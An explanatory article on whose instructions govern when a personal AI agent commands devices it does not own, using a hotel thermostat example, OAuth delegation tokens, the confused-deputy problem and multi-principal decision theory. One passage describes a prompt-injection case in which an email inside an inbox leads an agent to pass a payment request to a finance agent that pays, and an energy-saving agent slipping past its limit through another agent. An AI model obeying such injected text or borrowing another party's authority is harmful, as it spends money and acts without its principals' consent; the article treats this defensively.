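# Whose Instructions Prevail When a Personal AI Agent Commands Devices It Does Not Own

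## The parties, the machines and the points in dispute

A personal AI agent, or personal assistant, is software built on a language model that acts for one person and can send commands to other systems. Many of those systems belong to someone else, such as a hotel's thermostats, an employer's payroll database or a city's traffic signals. When an agent sends a command to one of these systems, at least two parties have a claim to decide what happens: the agent's user and the system's owner. The subject draws on computer security, which provides methods for passing permission between programs, on research into how language models treat instructions, and on the law of access and liability.

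Hotel guests have been able to control their rooms through their own phones for about a decade. Fortune (2016) reported that the Aloft hotel chain let guests control the lights and thermostat through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on an iPhone or an in-room iPad. A guest could ask Siri to turn off the bathroom light, for example. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, contrasts agents built on language models with older software that runs on unambiguous input such as a button click. These agents have to infer from free text, documents or recordings both what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to give. An agent may turn "Keep me comfortable and don't waste energy" into a dozen commands that the guest never sees.

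### The parties

The user is the person for whom the agent acts. The agent may give part of the job, such as reducing energy use, to a further agent, which is a separate program. The device owner is whoever owns or operates the commanded machine and sets its rules. Owners have begun to use agents as well. In May 2026 Hospitable, which sells software to short-term rental hosts, offered tools that connect a host's own AI assistant to the smart devices in the host's properties. One forum member asked whether the assistant could add codes to a door lock.

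The device maker determines what an owner can control. Cao (2026), in *How AI-Powered Smart Thermostats Can Help Hotels Reduce Energy Waste*, describes software that lets front-desk staff override a preset temperature program for a single room when a guest complains. Cao works for a thermostat maker and has a product to sell, but the example still illustrates the maker's role. If the maker leaves that function out, the front desk cannot make the exception through the software, whatever the hotel's policy. Public authorities make rules that neither owner nor user can waive, such as a fire code requiring that a door open from the inside.

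The parties also include bystanders. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one user and found that these assistants regularly involve other people. Some of those people, like a companion asleep in the guest's room, never operate the assistant, but it picks up their speech or its actions affect them. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the assistants are built, since the standard chat format has a single slot for "user" and training commonly reduces people's preferences to one score. Their review includes risks that researchers only anticipated as well as risks they observed, so it shows where problems can arise but not how often they do.

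A principal is anyone whose instructions an agent or a device has reason to follow. Chen and colleagues use the word only for users. The wider sense suits this subject better because the thermostat has reason to follow the hotel's instructions, even though the hotel is not the assistant's user.

### Room 412

This case and its numbers are invented. A hotel guest in room 412 uses a personal assistant, which has enlisted an energy-saving agent. Three permissions govern the thermostat.

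| Who gives the permission | Who receives it | Range | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Guest | 18 to 24 °C | 11:00 on the day of departure |
| Guest | Assistant | 19 to 22 °C | None of its own |
| Assistant | Energy-saving agent | 20 to 21 °C | Two hours |

The guest may also open the door of the room but may not issue keys to others, because a key would let someone else come back when the guest is away. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) describes a system with a similar restriction for visitors who bring their own devices into somebody's home. The owner puts the living room's locks, televisions and bulbs into a group, and a policy lets friends use every function of that group except changing the lock's configuration.

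### Permission, priority and responsibility

People arguing about commands like these often conflate three questions: whether a command is permitted, which of two permitted commands takes priority, and who is responsible for the result.

Each permission covers one party giving one command to one machine. The assistant exceeds its permission if it sends the thermostat a setting of 23 °C, even though the guest could have set that temperature by hand.

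Priority matters only when both commands are permitted. Suppose the guest turns the dial to 23 °C while the energy-saving agent, still within its two hours, sends 20 °C. Each command is within the range allowed to that party, but the room can have only one temperature. The ranges in the table limit what each party may ask for but don't rank the parties, so the hotel needs another rule, such as "the latest command wins" or "a person beats a program".

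Responsibility can be unclear even when every command was permitted and no commands conflicted. If the energy-saving agent holds the room at 20 °C and a frail companion falls ill, somebody may have to pay compensation, and the table does not show who.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds part of this separation into a formal scheme. Ownership ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. The owner in this scheme is the agent's owner, so the guest and not the hotel. The distinction between ownership and delegation is useful after the two hours have run out. The energy-saving agent can no longer change the temperature, but it still has to be settled who is responsible for what it did. The scheme fits the assistant better than it fits the energy-saving agent, which got its permission from another program and may be run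 by a different company.

The sharpest dispute is over whether the owner can refuse a command because software sent it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent only exercises the entitlement its user already has. On their view, an owner may restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available. A guest who may set the thermostat between 18 and 24 °C could therefore have software set it within that range. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has put a claim of this kind before a court.

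*Delegation Rights* (2026) considers three possible holders of residual control, the authority to decide whatever existing rules leave open: the platform, the user, or a regime that certifies agents. It defines a narrow right that the user could withdraw at any time. The agent would act as the user's representative, not as a new account holder, and could do nothing that the user's own contract and technical permissions exclude. Such a right would give a guest no authority over the hotel's 24 °C ceiling.

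Both works are about websites and online accounts, and their argument applies better to some machines than to others. It is easy to accept for the heating in room 412, where a mistake means some discomfort and wasted energy. It is harder to accept for the door, because a software error could let a stranger in, and Pattison and colleagues themselves accept that sort of concrete harm as grounds for a restriction.

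### Authentication, authorization, delegation and impersonation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. When a request for 21 °C arrives, the hotel's system must verify both the assistant's identity and that the person using it is the guest in room 412, not the one in 411. Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. Even a guest who has proved their identity cannot have a second key issued, because the hotel has not given guests that power.

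In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say that an outside party, such as the hotel, should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. They add auditability, meaning that all parties can check that nobody has altered the credentials. In the hotel, auditability matters mostly afterwards, when the guest and manager disagree about who turned up the heating.

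An agent can use somebody else's authority through delegation or impersonation. Engineers take their definitions of these terms from *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. This technical standard extends OAuth, the usual way for a person to give one online service limited access to an account at another. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents the user. Under impersonation, the agent is "indistinguishable" from the user to the receiving system. The two differ in what that system can see, not in how much power the agent receives, since Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can also be limited in scope or time, or to a single use.

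If the guest gives the assistant the password to the hotel's app, the assistant acts by impersonation. If it then sets the temperature to 24 °C, the hotel's log records that the guest did it. The hotel cannot enforce the 22 °C ceiling the guest set for the assistant, because it cannot tell the assistant from the guest, whose own limit is 24 °C. With delegation, the assistant would present a token, a signed piece of data stating what its holder may do, where and until when. The token would name both the guest and the assistant, so the hotel could hold the assistant to 22 °C or shut it out without locking the guest out of the app.

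South reported in October 2025 that agents often impersonated their users, especially agents that operate a web browser as a person would, and recommended delegation instead. According to South, existing methods work well within a single organisation but have large gaps when a request crosses from one organisation to another. Requests from a guest's assistant to a hotel's devices always do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has so far set this case aside. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents within enterprises and excluded "external agents from untrusted sources" from its initial effort. In November 2026 the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), carried a summary of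 the comments received and a request for more. The institute had not yet issued a guideline.

### The confused deputy

A system can authenticate every party correctly, check every permission, and still do something without an order from anyone entitled to give one. The classic example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

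Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company wanted statistics on how people used the language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, was kept. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user who had learned that name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

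Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the company added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the user and another from the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

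His remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request. The compiler uses that capability to write the output and its own to write the statistics. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't pass one to the compiler.

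*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. Let U be the requester, D the deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the requester lacks the right;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D exercises (o, r) as a consequence.

In room 412, U could be the energy-saving agent, which may not set the thermostat above 21 °C, and D the assistant, which may set it to 22 °C. If the energy-saving agent asks the assistant for 22 °C and the assistant passes the command on under its own permission, the thermostat accepts it and the energy-saving agent has bypassed its limit. Hardy's remedy would have the assistant forward the request under the energy-saving agent's permission, so the thermostat would reject it.

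The four conditions are too broad, however, because they also cover cases where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a guest who is cold at 24 °C rings the front desk, and a clerk with the power to override the program sets 25 °C. All four conditions hold: the guest lacked the right to override the program, the clerk had it, the guest asked and the clerk acted. But the clerk chose to use the hotel's authority and was entitled to. The conditions omit Hardy's point that the compiler used the company's authority where it should have used the user's.

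AI agents make that mistake easier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names three differences from the older case. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on how its input is worded; authority is spread over a chain of people, companies and programs; and the harmful request can arrive inside an email or a document, a technique known as prompt injection. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The second agent is unlikely to object because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

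*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the employer's version, in which an employee with no access to the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, looks it up. In the city's version, a resident's assistant sends a request to a public machine such as a traffic signal or a water valve, and wrongly granting the request can injure bystanders. South therefore wants agents that run such systems to work within fixed safety limits and to refer any high-consequence decision outside those limits to a human operator.

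## How owners, users and public authorities are ranked

### The nested rule

The permissions in room 412 are nested because each party received its permissions from another party with wider ones. A command is permitted only if every grant in that chain covers it and law and safety allow it. Let L be the commands that law and safety allow, H the hotel's grant to the guest, G the guest's grant to the assistant, and E the assistant's grant to the energy-saving agent. The intersection symbol ∩ denotes the commands that belong to all the sets it joins.

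- The guest may send any command in L ∩ H.
- The assistant may send any command in L ∩ H ∩ G.
- The energy-saving agent may send any command in L ∩ H ∩ G ∩ E.

If no law rules out the temperatures in question, the rule gives these results:

| Command | From the guest | From the assistant | From the energy-saving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 20 °C | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
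| 23 °C | Permitted | Refused | Refused |

The response to a request for 23 °C depends on who sends it, so the rule works only with delegation, not impersonation. The response to a request for 17 °C depends on where the chain of authority starts. A front-desk clerk gets authority directly from the hotel, and H, which limits guests, does not limit the clerk.

Deadlines intersect in the same way as temperatures. The guest gave the assistant no deadline, but the assistant's permission still ends at 11:00 on the day of departure, because the guest's does. If the assistant enlists the energy-saving agent at 10:00 that morning, the agent's two-hour permission lasts only one hour.

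The rule also protects the hotel when someone further down the chain of delegation carelessly grants too much permission. If a guest told the assistant it could use any temperature from 15 to 30 °C, the assistant could still set only 18 to 24 °C.

Everyone in the chain has a veto, and the order of the sets doesn't change their intersection, so the rule isn't really a ranking. The guest's refusal to let the assistant go above 22 °C binds it as firmly as the hotel's refusal to let it go above 24 °C. But the guest can raise the assistant's ceiling only as far as 24 °C, and only the hotel can raise it further.

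### Two guests, two permitted orders

Suppose the hotel registers the guest's companion as a second guest with the same temperature range, and one of them asks for 19 °C while the other asks for 23 °C. Both commands lie in L ∩ H, so the nested rule allows both. Intersecting the two commands doesn't help, since no temperature is both 19 and 23 °C. Each of the usual tie-breaking rules fails in some cases.

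The hotel could rank the guests in advance, for instance by giving priority to the guest who booked the room. Fixed ranks are predictable, and they work well where everyone accepts the reason for them, as when an ambulance gets priority at a traffic signal. But the lower-ranked guest may be cold for the whole stay so that the other can be slightly more comfortable. Ranking by booking would also favor the guest who booked even if the other were ill.

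Ordinary thermostats follow the latest command, though some contracts penalise customers for overriding an earlier one. Under Rush Hour Rewards, a programme in which utilities adjust customers' thermostats when demand is high, Google tells customers in British Columbia that they can override an adjustment by turning the dial but may lose the reward if they do. Following the latest command is tolerable between people, who have to walk to the dial, but much worse between programs, which can send another command with almost no effort. Two assistants could reverse each other's settings all night, and the one that checked the temperature more often would usually prevail.

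Averaging gives 21 °C, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose one guest wants 22 °C and another wants 23 °C. Averaging their true preferences gives 22.5 °C, but the second guest can get 23 °C by asking for 24 °C. The first can then bring the average down to 22 °C by asking for 20 °C. To get back to 23 °C, the second would have to ask for 26 °C, which is above the hotel's ceiling. The room therefore settles at 22 °C because of where the ceiling happens to be. Averaging also doesn't work for a lock, because a lock can't be half open.

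The guests could avoid that bargaining by taking turns, with one choosing the temperature on the first night and the other on the second. This is reasonable when both want comfort, but not if the cold night would make a frail companion ill. Taking turns also works only for decisions that recur, and some guests stay just one night.

The last option is to ask a human. Since the two guests already disagree, the front desk clerk must decide, and the clerk needs one of the other rules to do so. It is also a problem if one guest's assistant reports the dispute, because that assistant works for one of the parties. At three in the morning the clerk may take a while to answer, and the thermostat must be set to some temperature until then.

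A workable policy for a hotel would put a stated medical need first, then the latest command from a person, and would limit how often programs may change the setting. Two guests without a medical need could still keep reversing each other's changes, but the hotel could probably tolerate this.

### A weighted sum within a permitted set

Researchers have tried to replace such rules with a single calculation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that serves N users and must choose an action a. Each user i has a utility function Uᵢ, a number for how good the action is for that user, and a weight wᵢ of zero or more. The assistant should

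maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), subject to a ∈ F.

F is the set of actions that an explicit policy permits. It excludes actions that satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request, and actions that reveal private information to people the policy does not authorise to see it. Each utility may also depend on the user's private circumstances and level of authority.

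Suppose each of the two guests feels discomfort that grows with the square of the difference between the room temperature t and the temperature they prefer. Then U₁ = −(t − 19)² and U₂ = −(t − 23)². If the weights add up to one, the formula's best temperature is 19w₁ + 23w₂. Equal weights give 21 °C, so averaging is a special case. A weight of three quarters for the guest who prefers 23 °C gives 22 °C, and a weight of nine tenths gives 22.6 °C. If the assistant sends the command, however, the upper limit of F is 22 °C, so the room can't be set any warmer than that.

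The answer depends heavily on how discomfort is assumed to grow. If it grew in proportion to the distance, a weight of 0.6 would be enough to give the second guest the full 23 °C within the hotel's range. Who should prevail therefore still has to be decided through the choice of weights and utility functions, and Yang and colleagues specify that the weights come from outside.

The formula can treat the owner in two ways. The hotel's wish to save energy could be one more term in the sum, and a guest with a strong enough preference could then outweigh it. Or the hotel could set the boundary of F, and a guest could not go past 24 °C however strong the preference. The nested rule takes the second approach. The law and the owner set the limits of F, and the sum includes only the people whose orders are permitted.

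Yang and colleagues tested three simple cases of the formula. In the first, a senior user's instruction completely overrides a conflicting junior one. In the second, a list states who may see each resource. In the third, everyone invited to a meeting counts equally, and the time must suit all required attendees. The experiments therefore measure whether language models follow a stated policy, not whether they can find suitable weights for two guests. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating seniority as the natural source of authority. They would instead derive authority from ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the assistant's decision.

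### When the principals disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can be a mistake if the principals have different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that several principals set up together. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no change could benefit one principal without making another worse off, as judged by each principal's own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities when the principals share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that this no longer holds when beliefs differ.

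Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, whose probabilities are reversed, would also expect 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

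A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this bet. With equal weights of 0.5, an even split scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and giving either person the whole cake scores 0.5 × 30 = 15. The colour doesn't change these scores, so the robot always splits the cake. Critch and Russell checked the other possible weights and found that every one leaves at least one person below 27.

Their main theorem says how the weights have to move. The agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed:

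current weight of principal j = wʲ × Pʲ(observations, given the agent's actions).

It also uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that principal. In the example, when the cake is red, the equal starting weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor and Harsanyi's fixed sum would apply.

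The theorem applies to an agent that acts for a finite number of steps, remembers everything it has observed, and may choose at random between policies at the start. Its most demanding assumption, which Critch and Russell call critical, is that the principals know one another's beliefs before they create the agent and still disagree. The theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be.

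The result is odd when applied to room 412. Suppose the two guests share an assistant, and one is 90% sure each night will be cold while the other is 90% sure it will be mild. If neither guest's beliefs allow for learning from earlier nights, then after three cold nights the ratio of the first guest's weight to the second's is 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. The assistant would practically ignore the second guest, who feels the cold as much as before. That guest could also walk over and turn the dial, but Critch and Russell leave principals who keep some control like this to future work.

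The bet also produces less in total than an even split, even though it appeals to both parties. Whatever the colour of the cake, one person ends up with 30 and the other with nothing, while an even split always produces a total of 40. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 only because they hold incompatible beliefs about the colour. Companies negotiating a joint venture may be happy to settle such bets through a contract, but a bet is a poor way to decide how to heat a bedroom.

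### When the principals have a reason to mislead

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what everyone wants. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that has to find out from people who may gain by misleading it. Each person first demonstrates what they like by acting, and the robot then acts to maximise a combined measure, such as the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person's total payoff has two parts:

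α × (payoff while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (payoff from what the robot does afterwards).

Fickinger and colleagues call a method straightforward if every person has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. When α is so small that the demonstration hardly matters in itself, a voting theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either restrict the result to two possibilities or let a single person choose. A robot that uses chance can do little more than pick at random among methods of roughly these two kinds.

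This gives fixed rank an advantage. If the person who booked the room always decides, that person has no reason to lie and nobody else's lie has any effect. Voting is also fairly safe from lying when the device is a lock that can only be open or shut, but a thermostat with seven settings looks harder.

The theorem may not apply to heating, because it assumes that people can have any preferences. Most people have one favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it. The hotel could then set a default of 21 °C and use the median of the default and the two guests' requests. If the guests want 22 and 23 °C, the result is 22 °C. The guest who wants 23 °C gains nothing by asking for 24 °C, since the median stays the same, and the other guest already has the preferred temperature. Guests therefore cannot gain by exaggerating, as they could under averaging, but the result now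 depends a good deal on the hotel's choice of default.

Fickinger and colleagues demonstrated the incentive to mislead in a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features that people might value. The robot watched one route from each of two people and inferred a single set of preferences from both. The second person gave the features values of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person valued only the first feature, which the second also liked, the second person did best by taking their favourite route. When the first person valued only the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, the solver found that the second person did better by taking a different route to influence what the robot learned.

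People have less reason to lie about their preferences when they have to live with the results. In another model, people take turns controlling the robot and receive the payoff from each choice, and then the robot makes one choice by plurality vote. A guest who wants 23 °C but sets 24 °C to influence the vote has to sit in a room that is too warm for them. Let C be an upper limit on how much anyone values their favourite option, and ε a lower limit on the gap in value between anyone's favourite and next-best options. If each person gets more than 2C/ε turns, honesty is everyone's best strategy, more than two results remain possible and nobody is a dictator.

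The difficulty is the number of turns required. With C at 0.6 and ε at 0.1, each person needs more than 12. Two guests would therefore need at least 26 turns before the robot made a decision, which is too many for a weekend, although a family might take that many in a month. Shorter demonstrations help less. For three people and three options, with the same weight on demonstrating as on the robot's decision, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that one ninth of the possible sets of preferences were open to manipulation if people announced their choice but not if they demonstrated it.

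Even when people choose honestly, a robot may not learn enough to maximise the sum of their payoffs. If one guest always picks 19 °C and the other always picks 23 °C, the robot can't tell from their choices which of them would suffer more at 21 °C. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with several people, though not with one, the robot's losses can keep growing in proportion to time even if everyone picks their favourite without error. They also designed a method that carries out a person's choice only if that person has not picked it before, which pushes people to reveal their second and third preferences. This limits the loss but does not remove it.

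That December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the idea for people who do some useful work before the robot takes over, in a second paper with the same main title. Both papers add people's payoffs together, so they depend on comparing one person's comfort with another's. The July paper makes this comparison by giving everyone the same total utility to spread across the options. A frail guest and a healthy one would then count equally, which a hotel might want to avoid.

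### Whether the owner always wins

A simpler rule, with much in its favor, is that the hotel decides because it owns the machine. The hotel pays for the energy and repairs, and it has to consider guests in other rooms on the same heating system. It can publish its limits before anyone books, so a guest who dislikes them can stay elsewhere. It is also easier to build a device that always gives its owner priority than one that balances strangers' interests, and the owner gains nothing by misreporting a preference to it.

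Tenancy shows the problem with making this a general rule. A landlord may own the thermostat in a flat, but the tenant has the right to live there, and housing codes in many cities require landlords to provide a minimum temperature in winter. In such a city, a landlord who capped the heating at 12 °C in winter would be breaking the law despite owning the thermostat. Hotel guests usually have weaker rights to their rooms than tenants have to their homes, so the owner has a stronger case for controlling the thermostat in a hotel room than in a rented flat.

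Disability can also override a house rule. A guest with a high spinal injury may be unable to sweat normally and may need the room at 17 °C, a degree below the hotel's minimum. In the United States, hotels must make reasonable modifications to their policies for guests with disabilities, unless the change would fundamentally alter the service. The hotel therefore can't refuse just because it owns the thermostat, though it may not have to allow 17 °C if a portable cooler would meet the guest's need.

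If the fire code requires an emergency exit to open from the inside, the door must open for anyone inside, including a visitor whom the hotel has given no permissions. This exception is narrow because it does not let anyone enter or issue keys.

These cases require a correction to the nested rule, which can only take commands away. Let D be the commands that the law obliges the owner to accept, and let ∪ join two sets into one that contains everything in either. The guest may then send any command in

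L ∩ (H ∪ D).

If the law did entitle the guest to 17 °C, D would contain that setting and the guest could use it despite the hotel's range. The assistant still could not set 17 °C, because the guest has limited it to 19–22 °C and the legal obligation is the hotel's. The guest would first have to widen the assistant's range.

"The owner always wins" is therefore a reasonable default for decisions the law leaves to the owner. But owners can sign these decisions away, and some discovered during hot weather that they had already done so.

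### The locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit, the power company Xcel Energy took control of thousands of home thermostats in Colorado and prevented the occupants from changing them for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79 °F, about 26 °C. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

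The customers had joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards, which let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. They received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine told Denver7 that the heat, heavy use of air conditioners and an unexpected outage in Pueblo had caused the emergency. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an adjustment.

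Xcel confirmed that the lock affected 22,000 customers. That was practically everyone enrolled in the programme in Colorado, which 9NEWS, a Denver television station, put at about 22,200. The number who tried to change the temperature and failed must be smaller, but nobody has published it. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) gives Xcel about 1.3 million customers in the state, so the lock reached fewer than 2% of them.

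The terms allowed it. 9NEWS reported that Xcel said on its website that customers could opt out of adjustments at any time, except in rare system emergencies. A spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner that customers learn of this when they enrol, but Talarico said he had no idea it could happen. In a follow-up, Denver7 reported that Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a service call.

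An evaluation from the year before helps explain the surprise. The consultancy Guidehouse had studied the programme's 2020 season, and Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) included its report. There were 15 events that summer, each lasting four or six hours and changing the setting by 4 °F (about 2 °C). In surveys after three events, 20% of respondents said they had opted out, as did 44% of those who had noticed the event. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that customers relied on the override. Guidehouse also found that advance notice came only through the thermostat's app, and few respondents recalled receiving it. It recommended clearer descriptions of the events and marketing that would "promote customer control of devices".

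In August 2026 Xcel Energy's enrolment page still said that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". It mentioned no exception for emergencies, though it referred readers to a separate Q&A page. Google, describing the same programme to Nest thermostat owners in 2024, warned that "critical" events could happen at any hour but also said that customers could stop participating at any time by changing the temperature. A customer who read only these pages would reasonably expect to be able to change the temperature during any event.

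Xcel is a company, and its priority over the thermostats came from a contract, though it used that priority to protect a public service. Romine's defence was that a few uncomfortable hours help everybody who depends on the grid. That is a good reason to have an emergency power, but before customers accept the $100, they should know that the power exists and who decides when there is an emergency. The terms of a similar programme at Colorado Springs Utilities let the utility call emergency events outside the summer season at its discretion.

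The same contract would be harder to defend in a hotel, because the hotel would sign it but the guest would feel the effects. Suppose the hotel had enrolled room 412 and the utility then allowed no cooling below 26 °C. The hotel lets the guest choose temperatures only up to 24 °C, so no setting would satisfy both limits. Neither the guest nor the assistant could set the temperature until the event ended, and the hotel would still collect the credit.

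## How a user's permission reaches someone else's system through OAuth

The hotel can apply the nested rule only if its systems can identify who sent a command and what the guest allowed the sender to do. Companies usually pass this information to one another through OAuth. South and colleagues give a typical example, in which a traveller lets an online calendar read an itinerary held by an airline. The airline asks the traveller for permission and issues the calendar a token that covers only the itinerary, so the calendar never needs the traveller's airline password.

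### Who asks, consents, issues and accepts

OAuth divides the work among four roles.

| Role | What it does | In room 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Asks for access | The assistant |
| Resource owner | Consents | The guest |
| Authorization server | Issues the token | The hotel's login system |
| Resource server | Accepts the token | The system that runs the thermostats |

An appendix to *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), follows an AI agent as it finds an outside tool and gets permission to use it. With an ordinary consent page, the same kind of exchange would go like this in the hotel:

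1. The assistant contacts the thermostat system without a token. The system refuses and points to a file that lists the hotel's authorization server and the permissions available.
2. The assistant makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the secret. It opens the hotel's login page on the guest's phone and sends along its own identifier, the permission it wants and the hash.
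3. The guest logs in, and the hotel asks whether this assistant may set the temperature in room 412. The guest agrees.
4. The hotel's server sends the guest's browser back to the assistant with a short code.
5. The assistant sends the server the code and the original secret. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 2 and issues an access token.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each command, and the thermostat system checks it.

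A malicious app on the phone might intercept the code in step 4, but it could not complete step 5 without the secret. The guest logs in on the hotel's own page in step 3, so the assistant never sees the password.

### Two grants for one thermostat

OAuth uses the term "resource owner" for the person who consents. The term fits someone with an airline account, but the guest in room 412 doesn't own the thermostat and can consent only because the hotel first gave the guest some control over it. The hotel's authorization server therefore has to apply two grants. At check-in, the hotel records the temperature range the guest may set and when that permission ends. The guest then sets a narrower range for the assistant on the consent page.

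OAuth standardises the second grant, from guest to assistant, and leaves the first, from hotel to guest, to the hotel's own records. If the hotel's programmers forget to make the server check those records, a guest who approves 15 to 30 °C will get the assistant a token for that whole range, even though every step of the OAuth flow worked correctly. A better server would apply the nested rule and limit the token to the range the guest is allowed to set. OAuth permits this, provided the server tells the assistant that the token covers less than it requested.

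OAuth normally expresses permissions as short labels called scopes, and a scope such as "thermostat.set" doesn't specify a minimum or maximum temperature. A later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, extends OAuth with structured fields that can specify these limits.

Permissions are harder to handle when two guests share one assistant. An OpenID Foundation working group raised this problem in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. OAuth assumes that a single resource owner grants access to a single client, but an agent in a workplace chat channel may serve twelve people with different permissions. The group says that current frameworks have no way to represent this, and mentions limiting the agent to actions that all twelve are permitted to take, or allowing any action that at least one of them is permitted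 to take. The first option is safer because nobody can use the agent to exceed their own permissions, but it makes the agent less useful each time someone with few permissions joins the channel.

### A token that names the guest and the assistant

The token from step 5 need not identify the assistant as a separate party. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines fields for identifying the assistant separately and a procedure for exchanging one token for another. A program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person, and may add an actor token, which represents whoever will act for that person. If the program sends only the subject token, the result can be impersonation but not delegation.

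Three main fields identify the parties. The "sub" field identifies the subject, here the guest. The "may_act" field in the guest's token identifies a party allowed to act for the guest. The "act" field in the new token identifies the party that is acting.

In room 412, the hotel would issue a token with the guest as "sub" and the assistant in "may_act". The assistant would send this to the hotel's server along with a token of its own. The server would check that the two match and issue something like this:

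```json
{
  "iss": "hotel-login",
  "aud": "hotel-room-controls",
  "sub": "guest-412",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7f3" },
  "exp": 1796641200,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "thermostat",
      "room": "412",
      "min_celsius": 19,
      "max_celsius": 22
    }
  ]
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept the token. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it represents 11:00 Greenwich time, the hotel's local time, on 7 December 2026, the day the guest leaves. The hotel's server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't change 22 to 24 without invalidating the signature. The token for the hotel's own app has no "act" field and carries the guest's wider range, so the thermostat system can distinguish the guest's commands from the assistant's.

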